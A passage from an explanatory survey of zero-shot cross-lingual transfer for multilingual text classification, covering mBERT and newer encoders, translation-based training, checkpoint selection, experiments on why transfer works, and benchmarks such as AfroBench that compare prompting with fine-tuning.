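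| Target language | Fine-tuned on target language | Fine-tuned on English | Transfer gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 62.0 | 48.1 | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| Spanish | 58.9 | 48.0 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| French | 58.8 | 45.4 | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| Japanese | 57.2 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 18.2 |
| Chinese | 55.1 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |

Transfer to German and Spanish is equally good as measured by the gap, but Spanish does three points better as measured by the loss, because mBERT does worse on Spanish reviews than on German ones even when fine-tuned on 200,000 Spanish examples. About a third of the gap for Chinese is not due to transfer.

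The gap and the loss disagree more sharply when the direction is reversed. A model fine-tuned on Chinese reviews classified 44.6 per cent of English ones correctly. The gap is 10.5 points from Chinese to English and 23.6 from English to Chinese, which suggests that Chinese is a much better source. But the loss is 18.7 points from Chinese to English and 15.4 from English to Chinese, which suggests that English is the better source. The gap from Chinese is small mainly because the model scored low even in Chinese.

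The gap can also grow while a model improves. With 12,500 English training reviews, mBERT scored 59.1 per cent in English and averaged 40.5 in the other five languages, a gap of 18.6 points. With all 200,000, it scored 63.3 and 44.0. Accuracy rose in every language, but the gap widened to 19.3 points. Most of the benefit came early, and the last doubling of the English data added 0.1 points to the average in the other languages.

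The transfer loss is the more useful number for deciding whether to pay for labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language either. The Chinese reviews are mostly about books, while those in the other languages are more varied. A model fine-tuned on Chinese reviews learns about the Chinese marketplace as well as the language, which may account for some of the 15.4 points.

When a model predicts star ratings, accuracy counts four stars for a five-star review as just as wrong as one star. Keung and colleagues therefore prefer mean absolute error, the average distance in stars between the predicted and true ratings. After fine-tuning on English, mBERT was slightly more accurate on Chinese than on Japanese, but its mean absolute error was larger on Chinese (0.93 stars) than on Japanese (0.84).

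### First results with mBERT

Wu and Dredze ran one of the first broad tests of mBERT, on five tasks and 39 languages. Two were classification tasks, XNLI and MLDoc. MLDoc is a collection of Reuters news stories in eight languages, sorted into four topics. The other three tasks were finding names, tagging parts of speech and parsing sentences. mBERT was competitive with earlier methods, which had generally relied on bilingual dictionaries or translated sentences.

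On MLDoc, mBERT averaged 90.8 per cent in the seven languages other than English when it was fine-tuned in the language of the test. When it was fine-tuned in English, it averaged 71.6, a transfer loss of 19 points. The losses ranged from 12.4 points in Chinese and 13.1 in German to 31.9 in Japanese. Guessing would get 25 per cent, so a great deal did transfer, but a news agency that could afford to label Japanese stories would have had good reason to do so.

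### Translating the training data

A team with labeled English texts can also use machine translation. In the method that Conneau and colleagues called translate-train, software translates the English training texts into the target language, the researcher copies over the labels, and the model trains on the result. In translate-test, software translates each incoming text into English, and an English classifier labels it. Neither method needs annotators who know the target language, so both are natural alternatives to direct transfer.

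In its basic form, translate-train requires a separate classifier for each language, and it depends on a translation system that may be poor or may not exist. The labels must also still be correct after translation, which is more likely for the topic of a news story than for the tone of a joke. Translate-test avoids the separate classifiers but requires translating every text before classifying it, which makes it slower in use.

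Hu and colleagues compared these methods using Google's own translation system. The scores are average accuracies across languages:

| Model and training data | XNLI | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 65.4 | 81.9 |
| mBERT, translated into the target language | 74.6 | 86.3 |
| mBERT, translated into all the languages and combined | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| BERT-large, English, with test texts translated into English | 76.8 | 84.4 |
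| XLM-R Large, English | 79.2 | 86.4 |

With the same encoder, translating the training data added 9.2 points on XNLI and 4.4 on PAWS-X. Changing the encoder helped about as much or more. XLM-R Large, pre-trained on far more text, scored higher on XNLI with only English training data than mBERT did with translated data. Researchers could also combine the two improvements by fine-tuning XLM-R on translated data. A paper that compares a new transfer method only with mBERT fine-tuned on English is using a weak baseline.

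The benefit of translate-train depends heavily on the language. In Wu and Dredze's XNLI results, it raised mBERT's average accuracy by 5.3 points, from 66.3 to 71.6. Accuracy rose from 50.4 to 65.3 in Swahili but fell from 69.5 to 67.8 in Vietnamese. Hu and colleagues found an average gain of 9.2 points with the same encoder, and a better translation system may account for some of the difference. XNLI's test pairs are themselves translated from English, which may favour models trained on translated text.

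### Other source languages

Machine translation also lets researchers test whether English is a good language to fine-tune in. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT separately on the XNLI training data in each of the 15 languages and tested every version in all of them. They repeated this with mT5-Base, a multilingual model that has an encoder but also generates text. The 14 non-English training sets are machine translations of the English one, so the training sets differ only in language.

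They measured transfer as a ratio, which they call relative zero-shot ability:

Z(S → T) = A(S, T) / A(T, T)

In the Amazon data, for example, fine-tuning on English gives 78 per cent (48.1/62.0) of the accuracy on German that fine-tuning on German would give. The equivalent figure for Chinese is 72 per cent. Like the transfer loss, this ratio accounts for the difficulty of the target language. Turc and colleagues criticise XTREME's transfer gap for ignoring that difficulty. On XNLI, however, the denominator comes from machine-translated training data, so the ratio compares direct transfer with translate-train.

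English averaged 91.3 per cent with mBERT and 95.6 per cent with mT5. Several other languages did better. The table gives their averages relative to English, in percentage points:

| Source language (machine-translated) | mBERT | mT5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 |

Fine-tuning in Russian helped with Thai as well as with Bulgarian, a close relative of Russian, so language relatedness does not fully explain the advantage. Fine-tuning in German also beat fine-tuning in English on PAWS-X, by 1.3 points with mBERT and 1.0 with mT5. On question answering, which is not a classification task, English remained the best source language for mT5.

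It is odd that a machine translation works better than the original. Translation may add noise that stops a model from fitting the English examples too closely. To test this, the team trained models on XNLI's test pairs, which exist in both human and machine translation, and evaluated them on the validation pairs. Training in German beat training in English by 1.2 points with the human translations and 0.6 with the machine ones, and training in Russian beat it by 0.6 and 0.7. Machine translation therefore does not seem to be the cause.

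The Amazon reviews are a further check because people wrote them independently in each language. On the Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese test sets, mBERT averaged 43.0 per cent after fine-tuning on English and 43.4 after fine-tuning on German. The 0.4-point difference is no reason to prefer English and only weak support for German. Following the advice to translate English training data into German or Russian before fine-tuning may help with sentence pairs but do little for reviews.

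### Choosing a checkpoint

Many of these differences are only a point or two, and the standard procedure's results can vary by more than that. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, noticed that four papers had fine-tuned the same mBERT on the same English MLDoc stories and reported English accuracies between 93.2 and 94.2 per cent, but Japanese accuracies from 56.5 to 73.2. The 56.5 is Wu and Dredze's figure, so the large Japanese loss above may be due in large part to an unlucky run.

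The team then fine-tuned mBERT ten times with different random seeds, keeping the checkpoint with the best English validation score each time. On MLDoc, the ten chosen checkpoints looked almost identical in English:

| Ten runs on MLDoc | English validation | German | French | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 96.8 | 81.7 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Highest accuracy | 97.7 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
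| Difference | 0.9 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

On XNLI, the English scores were again within 0.9 points of each other. The French scores differed by 1.7 points and the Thai scores by 4.3.

A larger test set would not remove the variation between training runs. The MLDoc and XNLI test sets have 4,000 to 5,000 texts per language, enough for a 2.5-point difference to pass an ordinary significance test. But that test accounts only for chance in the selection of test texts, not in the training run, so a researcher could publish a "significant" improvement that another random seed would reverse.

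Accuracy also varied within a single run. The team saved a checkpoint after every 2 per cent of the training data, sampled pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a point, and counted how often the English validation score had changed in the same direction. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. For MLDoc, agreement ranged from 42 per cent in Japanese to 59 per cent in Spanish, while validation data in the target language agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. XNLI results were more mixed, with 88 per cent agreement in French but 35 per cent in Turkish, where the checkpoint that was better in English was usually worse on the test.

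*Don't Use English Dev* attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a model learned before. As mBERT adapts to the English examples, it may lose some of what connects English with other languages. Consistent with this, Wu and Dredze found that keeping mBERT's lower layers fixed during fine-tuning generally improved transfer, and that languages with low scores gained more.

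Suppose a fine-tuning run produces three checkpoints, and the researcher has validation data in both English and Thai.

| Checkpoint | English validation | Thai validation | Thai test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 81.6 | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Middle | 82.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Late | 82.4 | 51.0 | 51.4 |

Under the standard rule, the researcher picks the late checkpoint and reports 51.4. Using the Thai validation data, the researcher would pick the early one and report 54.8. Keung and colleagues call the second figure an oracle score and recommend publishing it next to the usual one. The model still trains only on English, and the Thai labels only help the researcher avoid a bad checkpoint.

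The objection is that a zero-shot experiment assumes those labels are unavailable and, as the paper notes, standard practice forbids using them to choose the model. XNLI has 2,490 labelled validation pairs per language and the Amazon corpus has 5,000 reviews. Someone with that many labelled texts would often do better to train on them, as Shode and colleagues' results with 410 Igbo film reviews suggest.

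Researchers have not consistently followed one rule for selecting models. Conneau and colleagues selected their main XNLI encoders on validation data in each target language, two years before XTREME specified English only. The developers of XLM-R used the validation sets of all the languages together. The Amazon results above also rely on target-language validation data, so the transfer losses would probably be larger with English-only validation. Turc and colleagues trained mBERT for a fixed five passes and used the final model, so they needed no validation data to choose a checkpoint, but the result still depends on the random seed.

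Oracle selection seems to help mainly by removing bad results. The best of the ten XNLI runs scored 57.3 in Thai under oracle selection and 55.3 under English selection, but the difference was only 71.4 to 71.3 in Vietnamese, and there was none in French. An oracle score is a reasonable way to compare two encoders because an unlucky checkpoint affects it less, but it does not predict the accuracy someone would get without labels in the target language. The English-selected score, averaged over several seeds and published with its range, is better for that and requires only more computing time.

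### Scores of newer encoders

Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) pre-trained mmBERT, a newer multilingual encoder than XLM-R, on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They added over 1,700 languages with little text only in the final phase of training, and found that this dramatically improved performance in those languages. They also report that mmBERT significantly outperforms the previous generation of encoders on classification.

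Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, provide a recent comparison under XTREME's rules. They tested the small version of mmBERT, two older compact encoders and their own new model, EdgeCoder-Multilingual, which has 61 million weights and covers 46 languages. All four went through the same pipeline, with the learning rate and checkpoint chosen on English validation data only. The last three columns below are calculated from their XNLI results for each language, except for the Thai scores, which are theirs:

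| Encoder | Weights (millions) | English | Average of 14 other languages | Transfer gap | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT-small | 141 | 85.7 | 72.8 | 12.9 | 70.7 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 118 | 81.5 | 70.1 | 11.4 | 67.8 |
| EdgeCoder-Multilingual | 61 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 16.8 | 33.9 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 135 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 21.1 | 37.9 |

Multilingual MiniLM has the smallest transfer gap, but mmBERT-small scored higher in 12 of the 14 target languages. The gap for mmBERT-small is larger only because its lead over MiniLM is even greater in English. mmBERT-small also had the highest average on PAWS-X, with 85.4 per cent across all seven languages, against 83.5 for EdgeCoder, 83.2 for MiniLM and 79.6 for DistilBERT.

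mmBERT-small's average XNLI score, including English, was 73.6 per cent. That is about eight points above the mBERT result in XTREME, though mmBERT-small has fewer weights. It is still more than five points below XLM-R Large's 2020 result, so it is not the best an encoder can do. Companies use compact encoders like mmBERT-small where speed and cost matter.

Shtopko and colleagues used a single seed and treat differences of about one point as noise. Differences in a single language may need a wider margin, given how much the Thai scores varied across the ten mBERT runs. The overall ranking looks more secure, because it stayed the same when the team instead chose the learning rate on the test data, which gives every model an unfair advantage. That change raised the averages over eight tasks in the languages that EdgeCoder covers by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

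EdgeCoder's gap comes partly from Thai, which its pre-training data did not include. It scored 33.9 per cent in Thai, about what guessing would achieve with three classes. Without Thai, its average in the other languages would be 70.5 and its gap 14.2. English validation data could not have revealed the failure, since EdgeCoder's English score was only a point below mmBERT-small's.

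## Experiments on why transfer between languages works

An encoder fine-tuned on English news stories might classify 80 per cent of German ones correctly for several reasons. It may have shared representations, meaning that it turns a German sentence and its English translation into similar vectors, so an output layer trained on English also works on German. The stories in the two languages may also share words and names. A classifier that links "Microsoft" and "Nasdaq" with corporate news can label many German stories correctly even if it handles the rest of the text badly. Finally, an encoder described as English-only may have learned some German directly from text in its pre-training data.

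These explanations can overlap. In 2019, Pires and colleagues suggested that shared tokens cause shared representations. Numbers and web addresses have the same starting vectors in every language, and pre-training may then pull the tokens around them into the same region. But *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) reports that the team also found a limit to this explanation. When the task was finding names in text, transfer with mBERT hardly depended on how many tokens two languages shared, although transfer with the original English BERT depended strongly on it.

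Comparing languages in an encoder that is already pre-trained cannot show why transfer works. Spanish shares more tokens with English than Hindi does, but its grammar is also more similar and there is more Spanish text online. Several teams have therefore pre-trained small models from scratch, changing one factor at a time.

### Removing shared tokens

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, pre-trained BERT encoders, each on Wikipedia text in two languages. To remove shared tokens without changing anything else, they created "Fake-English" by shifting the code number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English keeps the grammar, word order and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language. They then fine-tuned each encoder on inference pairs in English or Fake-English and tested it on XNLI.

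| Test language | Accuracy after English | Accuracy after Fake-English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 0.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.5 |

Differences this small could come from the random seed alone. The Russian and Hindi results are also weak evidence, because those languages use other scripts and already share few tokens with English. A better test uses the encoder pre-trained on English and Fake-English together. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, it scored 78.0 per cent on Fake-English and 77.5 on real English, so almost all of its performance transferred without any shared words.

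This does not prove that the encoder represents meaning in the same way in both languages. K and colleagues also tested pairs with the premise and hypothesis in different languages. The Spanish encoder scored 70.9 per cent when both sentences were Spanish, but 57.9 with a Fake-English premise and a Spanish hypothesis, and 61.1 with the languages swapped. If a word and its translation had interchangeable vectors, mixing the languages should have lowered the score only slightly. K and colleagues suggest that BERT may predict entailment by matching words in the hypothesis to words in the premise. This method works within any one language, so an encoder could transfer it from English to Spanish without connecting English words to Spanish ones very well.

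Shared tokens may also matter more when the languages are less alike. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan, 2021) measured transfer between four natural languages and versions of them with altered script, word order or syntax. Removing shared tokens significantly reduced transfer when the word order also differed. Fake-English has exactly the same word order as English, which may be why a score of 77.5 per cent was possible.

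### Word order and depth

K and colleagues tested the role of word order by swapping randomly chosen pairs of tokens within each sentence of the pre-training text, in both languages. They left the fine-tuning data in its normal order. With the heaviest shuffling, accuracy fell from 70.9 to 62.5 per cent in Spanish, from 65.7 to 53.6 in Russian and from 59.6 to 43.1 in Hindi. An encoder pre-trained on scrambled sentences is probably worse at inference in every language, and the published results don't include source-language scores for these encoders, so it is unclear how much of the drop is a loss of transfer.

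Evidence from natural languages supports the same conclusion. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) measured how much translation reorders the words in XNLI's sentences and compared this with mBERT's scores. The comparison suggested that mBERT relies partly on similar word order.

Even the encoders trained on shuffled sentences scored well above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, so they must have used something besides word order. Word frequency alone does not explain their scores, because accuracy was only 34.4 to 36.3 per cent when K and colleagues replaced the target-language text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies. Unlike the random words, the shuffled sentences still showed which words occur together.

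The number of layers had a clearer effect on transfer. K and colleagues compared encoders with 1 to 24 layers, making the deeper ones narrower so that each had between 133 and 139 million weights. They fine-tuned on Fake-English and tested on Russian:

| Layers | Fake-English | Russian | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
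| 12 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |

Going from 6 layers to 24 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on Fake-English but by 4.5 on Russian. The extra layers therefore seem to have improved transfer itself, as well as making the encoder better at inference. The number of attention heads (the parallel units in each layer that pass information between tokens) made little difference. With 12 layers, an encoder with a single head had a gap of 14.2 points, only 0.9 more than the standard version with 12 heads.

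### Moving an English encoder to a new language

mBERT and K and colleagues' encoders all learned their languages together. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested whether this joint training is necessary. Their method changes only the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. It has four steps:

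1. Pre-train a BERT encoder on English text.
2. Freeze all its layers and replace the English embeddings with random ones for the new language's own vocabulary. Train these on unlabelled text in that language, using the usual task of predicting hidden tokens.
3. Go back to the English embeddings, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on labelled English examples.
4. Swap in the new language's embeddings and test.

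The layers never train on the new language. If the method works, they must have learned something from English that is also useful elsewhere, and the new embeddings must have adapted to it. The table gives accuracy averaged over each benchmark's languages, including English:

| Method | XNLI | MLDoc | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| English encoder, new token embeddings | 67.8 | 81.2 | 86.0 |
| The same, with new position embeddings | 69.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
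| Bilingual encoder, shared vocabulary | 70.4 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Bilingual encoder, separate vocabularies | 71.1 | 80.8 | 87.5 |
| Word vectors matched across languages | 60.1 | 82.3 | 83.5 |

Position embeddings encode where each token stands in the sentence, so learning new ones lets the model adjust to a different word order. Relearning them brought the transplanted encoder to within two points of the bilingual ones on XNLI. Adding random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning raised its XNLI average further to 70.0 but lowered the other two averages. Joint training therefore helps somewhat but is not essential. The bilingual encoders with separate vocabularies did about as well as those with a shared one, which supports K and colleagues' result on shared tokens.

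The last row is a baseline for which Artetxe and colleagues trained word vectors for each language separately, matched them with a linear transformation, and trained an English encoder on top. It was about 11 points behind the best bilingual encoders on XNLI but had the highest score on MLDoc. A few keywords are often enough to tell whether a news story is about markets or government, so a good MLDoc score is weak evidence that a model has shared representations of whole sentences. Artetxe and colleagues suspected that other classification benchmarks might also be solvable from individual words, so they added a question-answering test. The basic version of their method scored 61.1 on it, against 67.0 for the bilingual encoders. Adding small trainable layers for the new language almost closed this gap.

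The method still needs a large amount of text in the new language, so it can't transfer a model to a language with almost no text. *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) builds on the same steps to adapt generative models to Russian. It notes that relearning embeddings takes much less data than pre-training from scratch.

### Other languages in "English" data

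The argument from a transplanted English encoder depends on the encoder having learned only from English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked the pre-training data of three models usually described as English. They ran a language classifier on each line and counted the tokens in lines it classified as non-English.

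BERT's data contained about 1.3 million non-English tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the total. The data for RoBERTa, a later encoder trained on far more web text, contained 222 million, or 0.78 per cent. These included 40 million tokens of Spanish, 38 million of German and 42 million of Albanian, with nearly all the Albanian coming from one collection of news stories. C4, the data for T5, contained an estimated 406 million, although its creators had filtered it to remove text in other languages. The counts are approximate because some of the flagged lines were in English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 flagged lines from each source and found 3 English lines in the C4 sample and 55 in the sample from a collection of stories.

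They then tested whether the stray text made a difference, using part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in about 50 languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of text in the language and a weaker one, −0.30, with grammatical distance from English. For BERT, the correlations were about 0.3 and −0.3.

RoBERTa had already learned some German before fine-tuning, so a good German score from it is not evidence that a model can handle German after learning only English, although skill at the task may still transfer from English labels. The same objection applies to the 2021 result in which a generative model trained mainly on English classified 81 per cent of German requests correctly. Readers can also learn little about a model's training data from its description as "English" unless the developers publish the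 data.

The evidence that stray text causes good performance is weaker. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested only encoders (for T5, its encoder half) and trained the taggers on labelled data in each target language, so they did not measure cross-lingual transfer of a task. Languages with more text online may also be easier for these models for other reasons, such as using the Latin alphabet. Pre-training the same model on purely English text would test the causal claim directly, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer consider it nearly impossible to filter data well enough at this scale.

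Stray non-English text is unlikely to explain Artetxe and colleagues' results, because they used Wikipedia, which is much cleaner. In the copy that Blevins and Zettlemoyer examined, about 1 million of 2 billion tokens were not English, and just 44 were Swahili. The transplanted encoder's layers could hardly have learned Swahili from so few tokens, yet its best version reached 62.5 per cent on Swahili inference, nearly 30 points above chance.

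### Generative models without shared tokens

Shared tokens seem to matter much more in generative models. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small GPT-style models on English and one other language. They controlled which tokens the languages shared by giving the second language its own copies of the rest. They also used XLM-R to rank the shared tokens by how similar their meanings were in the two languages, so they could keep only the more similar half or only the less similar half. They then fine-tuned the models on English inference pairs and tested them on XNLI, so the experiment measures cross-lingual transfer without prompting.

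| Test language | All shared tokens | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared, while English accuracy stayed between about 75 and 79 per cent in every setting. The loss in Spanish was 32 points, compared with 1.4 points in K and colleagues' encoders. Tokens with similar meanings were especially useful in Arabic and Chinese, where many of them are English words within Arabic or Chinese text. These tokens made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the training text.

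The two studies differed in pre-training text and tokenizer as well as model type, and neither trained both kinds of model under the same conditions. Their results therefore don't establish that encoders can connect languages without shared tokens and generative models cannot.

The balance between languages may also affect transfer. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained GPT-style models on two copies of English with separate tokens. When each copy made up half the data, the model predicted text slightly worse than a model trained on one half alone. When the split was 90 to 10, the model did as well on the rarer copy as a model trained on about twice as much of that copy alone. Models trained on a more uneven split also did better when fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks in the main copy and tested in the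 rarer one.

English usually dominates the training data of large generative models, so experiments with balanced data may understate how much those models transfer between languages. However, when Schäfer and colleagues used English and French instead of copies of English, they could not establish that imbalanced data improved transfer.

Facts seem to transfer even less than skills. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into the pre-training data of generative models, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied how often each fact appeared in each language and estimated how much one appearance in language B improved answers in language A, as a percentage of the improvement from one appearance in A. For English and Arabic, the figure was 0.9 per cent in a model with 360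 million weights and 5.9 per cent in one with 7 billion. For two copies of English with separate tokens, it was about zero at both sizes, but it rose to 82.7 per cent when matching tokens in the two copies shared half of each embedding.

This was a test of recall, so it doesn't contradict the encoder results. Gaber and colleagues argue that models can develop a similar structure for two languages without sharing knowledge about the world between them. Classification sometimes depends on such knowledge. A model might recognise praise in Arabic but misclassify an Arabic story about a bank because it learned that the company is a bank only from English text.

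The results on depth and shuffled word order and the benchmark scores from relearned embeddings come only from encoders, so applying them to current generative models would be a guess.

### Alignment as a predictor of scores

Alignment is the degree to which a model gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning in different languages. If transfer works through shared representations, it should be better between languages that are more closely aligned. Deshpande and colleagues found this pattern in their encoders: the alignment between two languages' embeddings had a correlation of 0.94 with transfer on natural language inference. This correlation alone doesn't show that training a model to align languages more closely would improve transfer.

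In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) gave XLM-R extra training on translated sentences in one of four language pairs, such as German and English or Korean and Kazakh. They used seven combinations of three objectives: bringing the representations of translated sentences closer together, doing the same for individual tokens, and predicting hidden tokens as in ordinary pre-training. They then fine-tuned each version in English on SIB-200, a dataset of sentences sorted into seven topics, and tested it in nine languages.

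The effect of alignment depended on how they fine-tuned the model. When they trained only the output layer, with the encoder frozen, the original XLM-R reached an accuracy of 0.72, and every version trained to align sentences scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the original reached 0.88, and the same versions scored within 0.01 of that. Aligning tokens alone reduced accuracy under both methods, by as much as 0.20 with a frozen encoder.

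Veitsman and colleagues attribute the missing gains to conflict between the two stages of training. They found that the weight changes that would improve alignment were often unrelated or opposed to those that would improve the task. This explanation fits part-of-speech tagging, their other task, better than topic classification, where the two sets of changes tended to point in partly the same direction. For topics, full fine-tuning on English may already achieve most of what alignment training would have added. With a frozen encoder, the best aligned version scored about 0.87, roughly the same as the original XLM-R after ordinary fine-tuning. The study tested only one encoder, so other models may respond differently.

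The evidence for generative models concerns whether alignment with English predicts performance. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) prompted models from three families, with 12 to 14 billion weights, to classify SIB-200 texts in 44 languages. They measured each language's alignment with English in 27 ways and calculated each measure's correlation with macro-F1 across the languages. One measure is how often a sentence's vector is closer to the vector of its translation than to that of any other sentence.

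| Model | Best of the 27 measures | Measure the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The first column makes alignment look more predictive than it is, because the best measure differs between models and can be identified only by running the classification task. The second column uses the measure that did well most often across the paper's three tasks. A correlation of 0.54 means that alignment accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in scores between languages. The highest correlation was 0.97, for the instruction-tuned Ministral 3, but that model scored only about 20 out of 100 in Amharic, and a single extreme language can raise a correlation considerably.

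The alignment measures and the classification task also use sentences from the same collection, which Al Ali and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the correlations. Someone with a few hundred translated sentences but no labels could use alignment to spot languages where a model is likely to do badly, but alignment would not be precise enough to replace a labelled test set.

These correlations also don't show that alignment causes good classification. A model with more Greek than Amharic in its training data would probably have both better alignment and better scores in Greek, even if neither caused the other. The correlations may not be specific to alignment with English, either. On the measure that best predicted scores in the instruction-tuned Qwen3, a language's alignment with English had a correlation of 0.996 with its average alignment with the other languages.

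## Benchmarks of prompting and fine-tuning across many languages

Alignment can indicate that a model will probably do badly in a language, but not whether a fine-tuned encoder would do better. Three benchmarks test this by comparing prompting and fine-tuning on the same texts in several languages: AfroBench for African languages, a 2025 study of eight widely spoken languages, and ScandEval for Germanic languages. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the sizes of the performance gaps they measured are out of date, though the reasons for the gaps may remain relevant for longer.

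### AfroBench

Ojo and colleagues tested 12 generative models on 22 datasets covering 15 tasks. The strongest were OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team also fine-tuned a smaller model for each task that had training data. For text classification, they used AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R adapted to African languages.

Their headline finding is that the generative models trail the fine-tuned ones by about 11.5 points on average. This is the difference between the fine-tuned average of 70.4 and the 58.9 listed for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average includes translation, summarisation and restoring missing accents, and the widest gap is in finding names in text, where AfroXLMR scored 84.6 and GPT-4o 40.7. The five text classification tasks give a different picture:

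| Task | AfroXLMR, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | AfroXLMR's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 4.1 |
| Topic | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.7 | −0.4 |
| Intent | 93.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 19.7 |
| Hate speech | 77.2 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 13.7 |
| Inference | 61.4 | 64.3 | 62.0 | −2.9 |
| Mean | 75.8 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 6.8 |

The gap shrinks to about 7 points. Intent detection accounts for more than half of it, and intent detection and hate speech detection together account for nearly all of it. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on topic classification and natural language inference.

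The languages themselves explain only part of the gap on intents. In a shorter version of the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 78.4 on intents in 14 African languages and 86.2 in English, so even its English score was below AfroXLMR's average in African languages. The prompts list the 40 intents by name only, and some of the names are cryptic ("food_last") or similar to one another ("pay_bill", "min_payment" and "bill_balance"). AfroXLMR was trained on labelled examples that show how the annotators distinguished the intents, while GPT-4o had only the names to go on.

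The language matters much more on inference, where GPT-4o scored 89.2 in English but 66.3 in the 14 African languages. Across the seven tasks in the shorter version, scores rose with the amount of text available online. Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes, had the highest average among the African languages, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, had the lowest.

GPT-4o's small lead on inference may be over zero-shot cross-lingual transfer rather than in-domain fine-tuning. The test pairs are human translations from *IrokoBench*, but Ojo and colleagues do not say which pairs they used to fine-tune AfroXLMR. If they used English pairs, as is usual with XNLI, AfroXLMR's score of 61.4 is a zero-shot transfer result.

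The open models did far worse. Gemma 2 27B, the best of them overall, averaged 49.4 on the five tasks, and Llama 3 8B scored 2.1 on intents, where guessing would give 2.5. Some of these scores probably reflect the evaluation method as well as the model. The team used label scoring for the open models' classification tasks, and long and unusual label names cause problems for that method. In English, Gemma 2 9B scored 36.3 on intents, about half the 72.1 of the older and smaller Gemma 1.1 7B. The newer model is unlikely to have understood English requests that much less well.

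### Reporting the best of five prompts

The scores in the table are for the best of five prompts, chosen separately for each model and dataset. Ojo and colleagues also published the average over all five, which shows how much this choice matters:

| Task | GPT-4o, best minus average | Gemini 1.5 Pro, best minus average | AfroXLMR's lead over GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.4 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
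| Topic | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Intent | 3.6 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Hate speech | 14.0 | 12.4 | 27.7 |
| Inference | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.5 |

With average prompts, AfroXLMR's mean lead over GPT-4o almost doubles, and GPT-4o no longer leads on any task. Smaller models can be even more sensitive to the choice of prompt. Gemma 2 9B scored 60.0 on sentiment with its best prompts and 48.3 on average.

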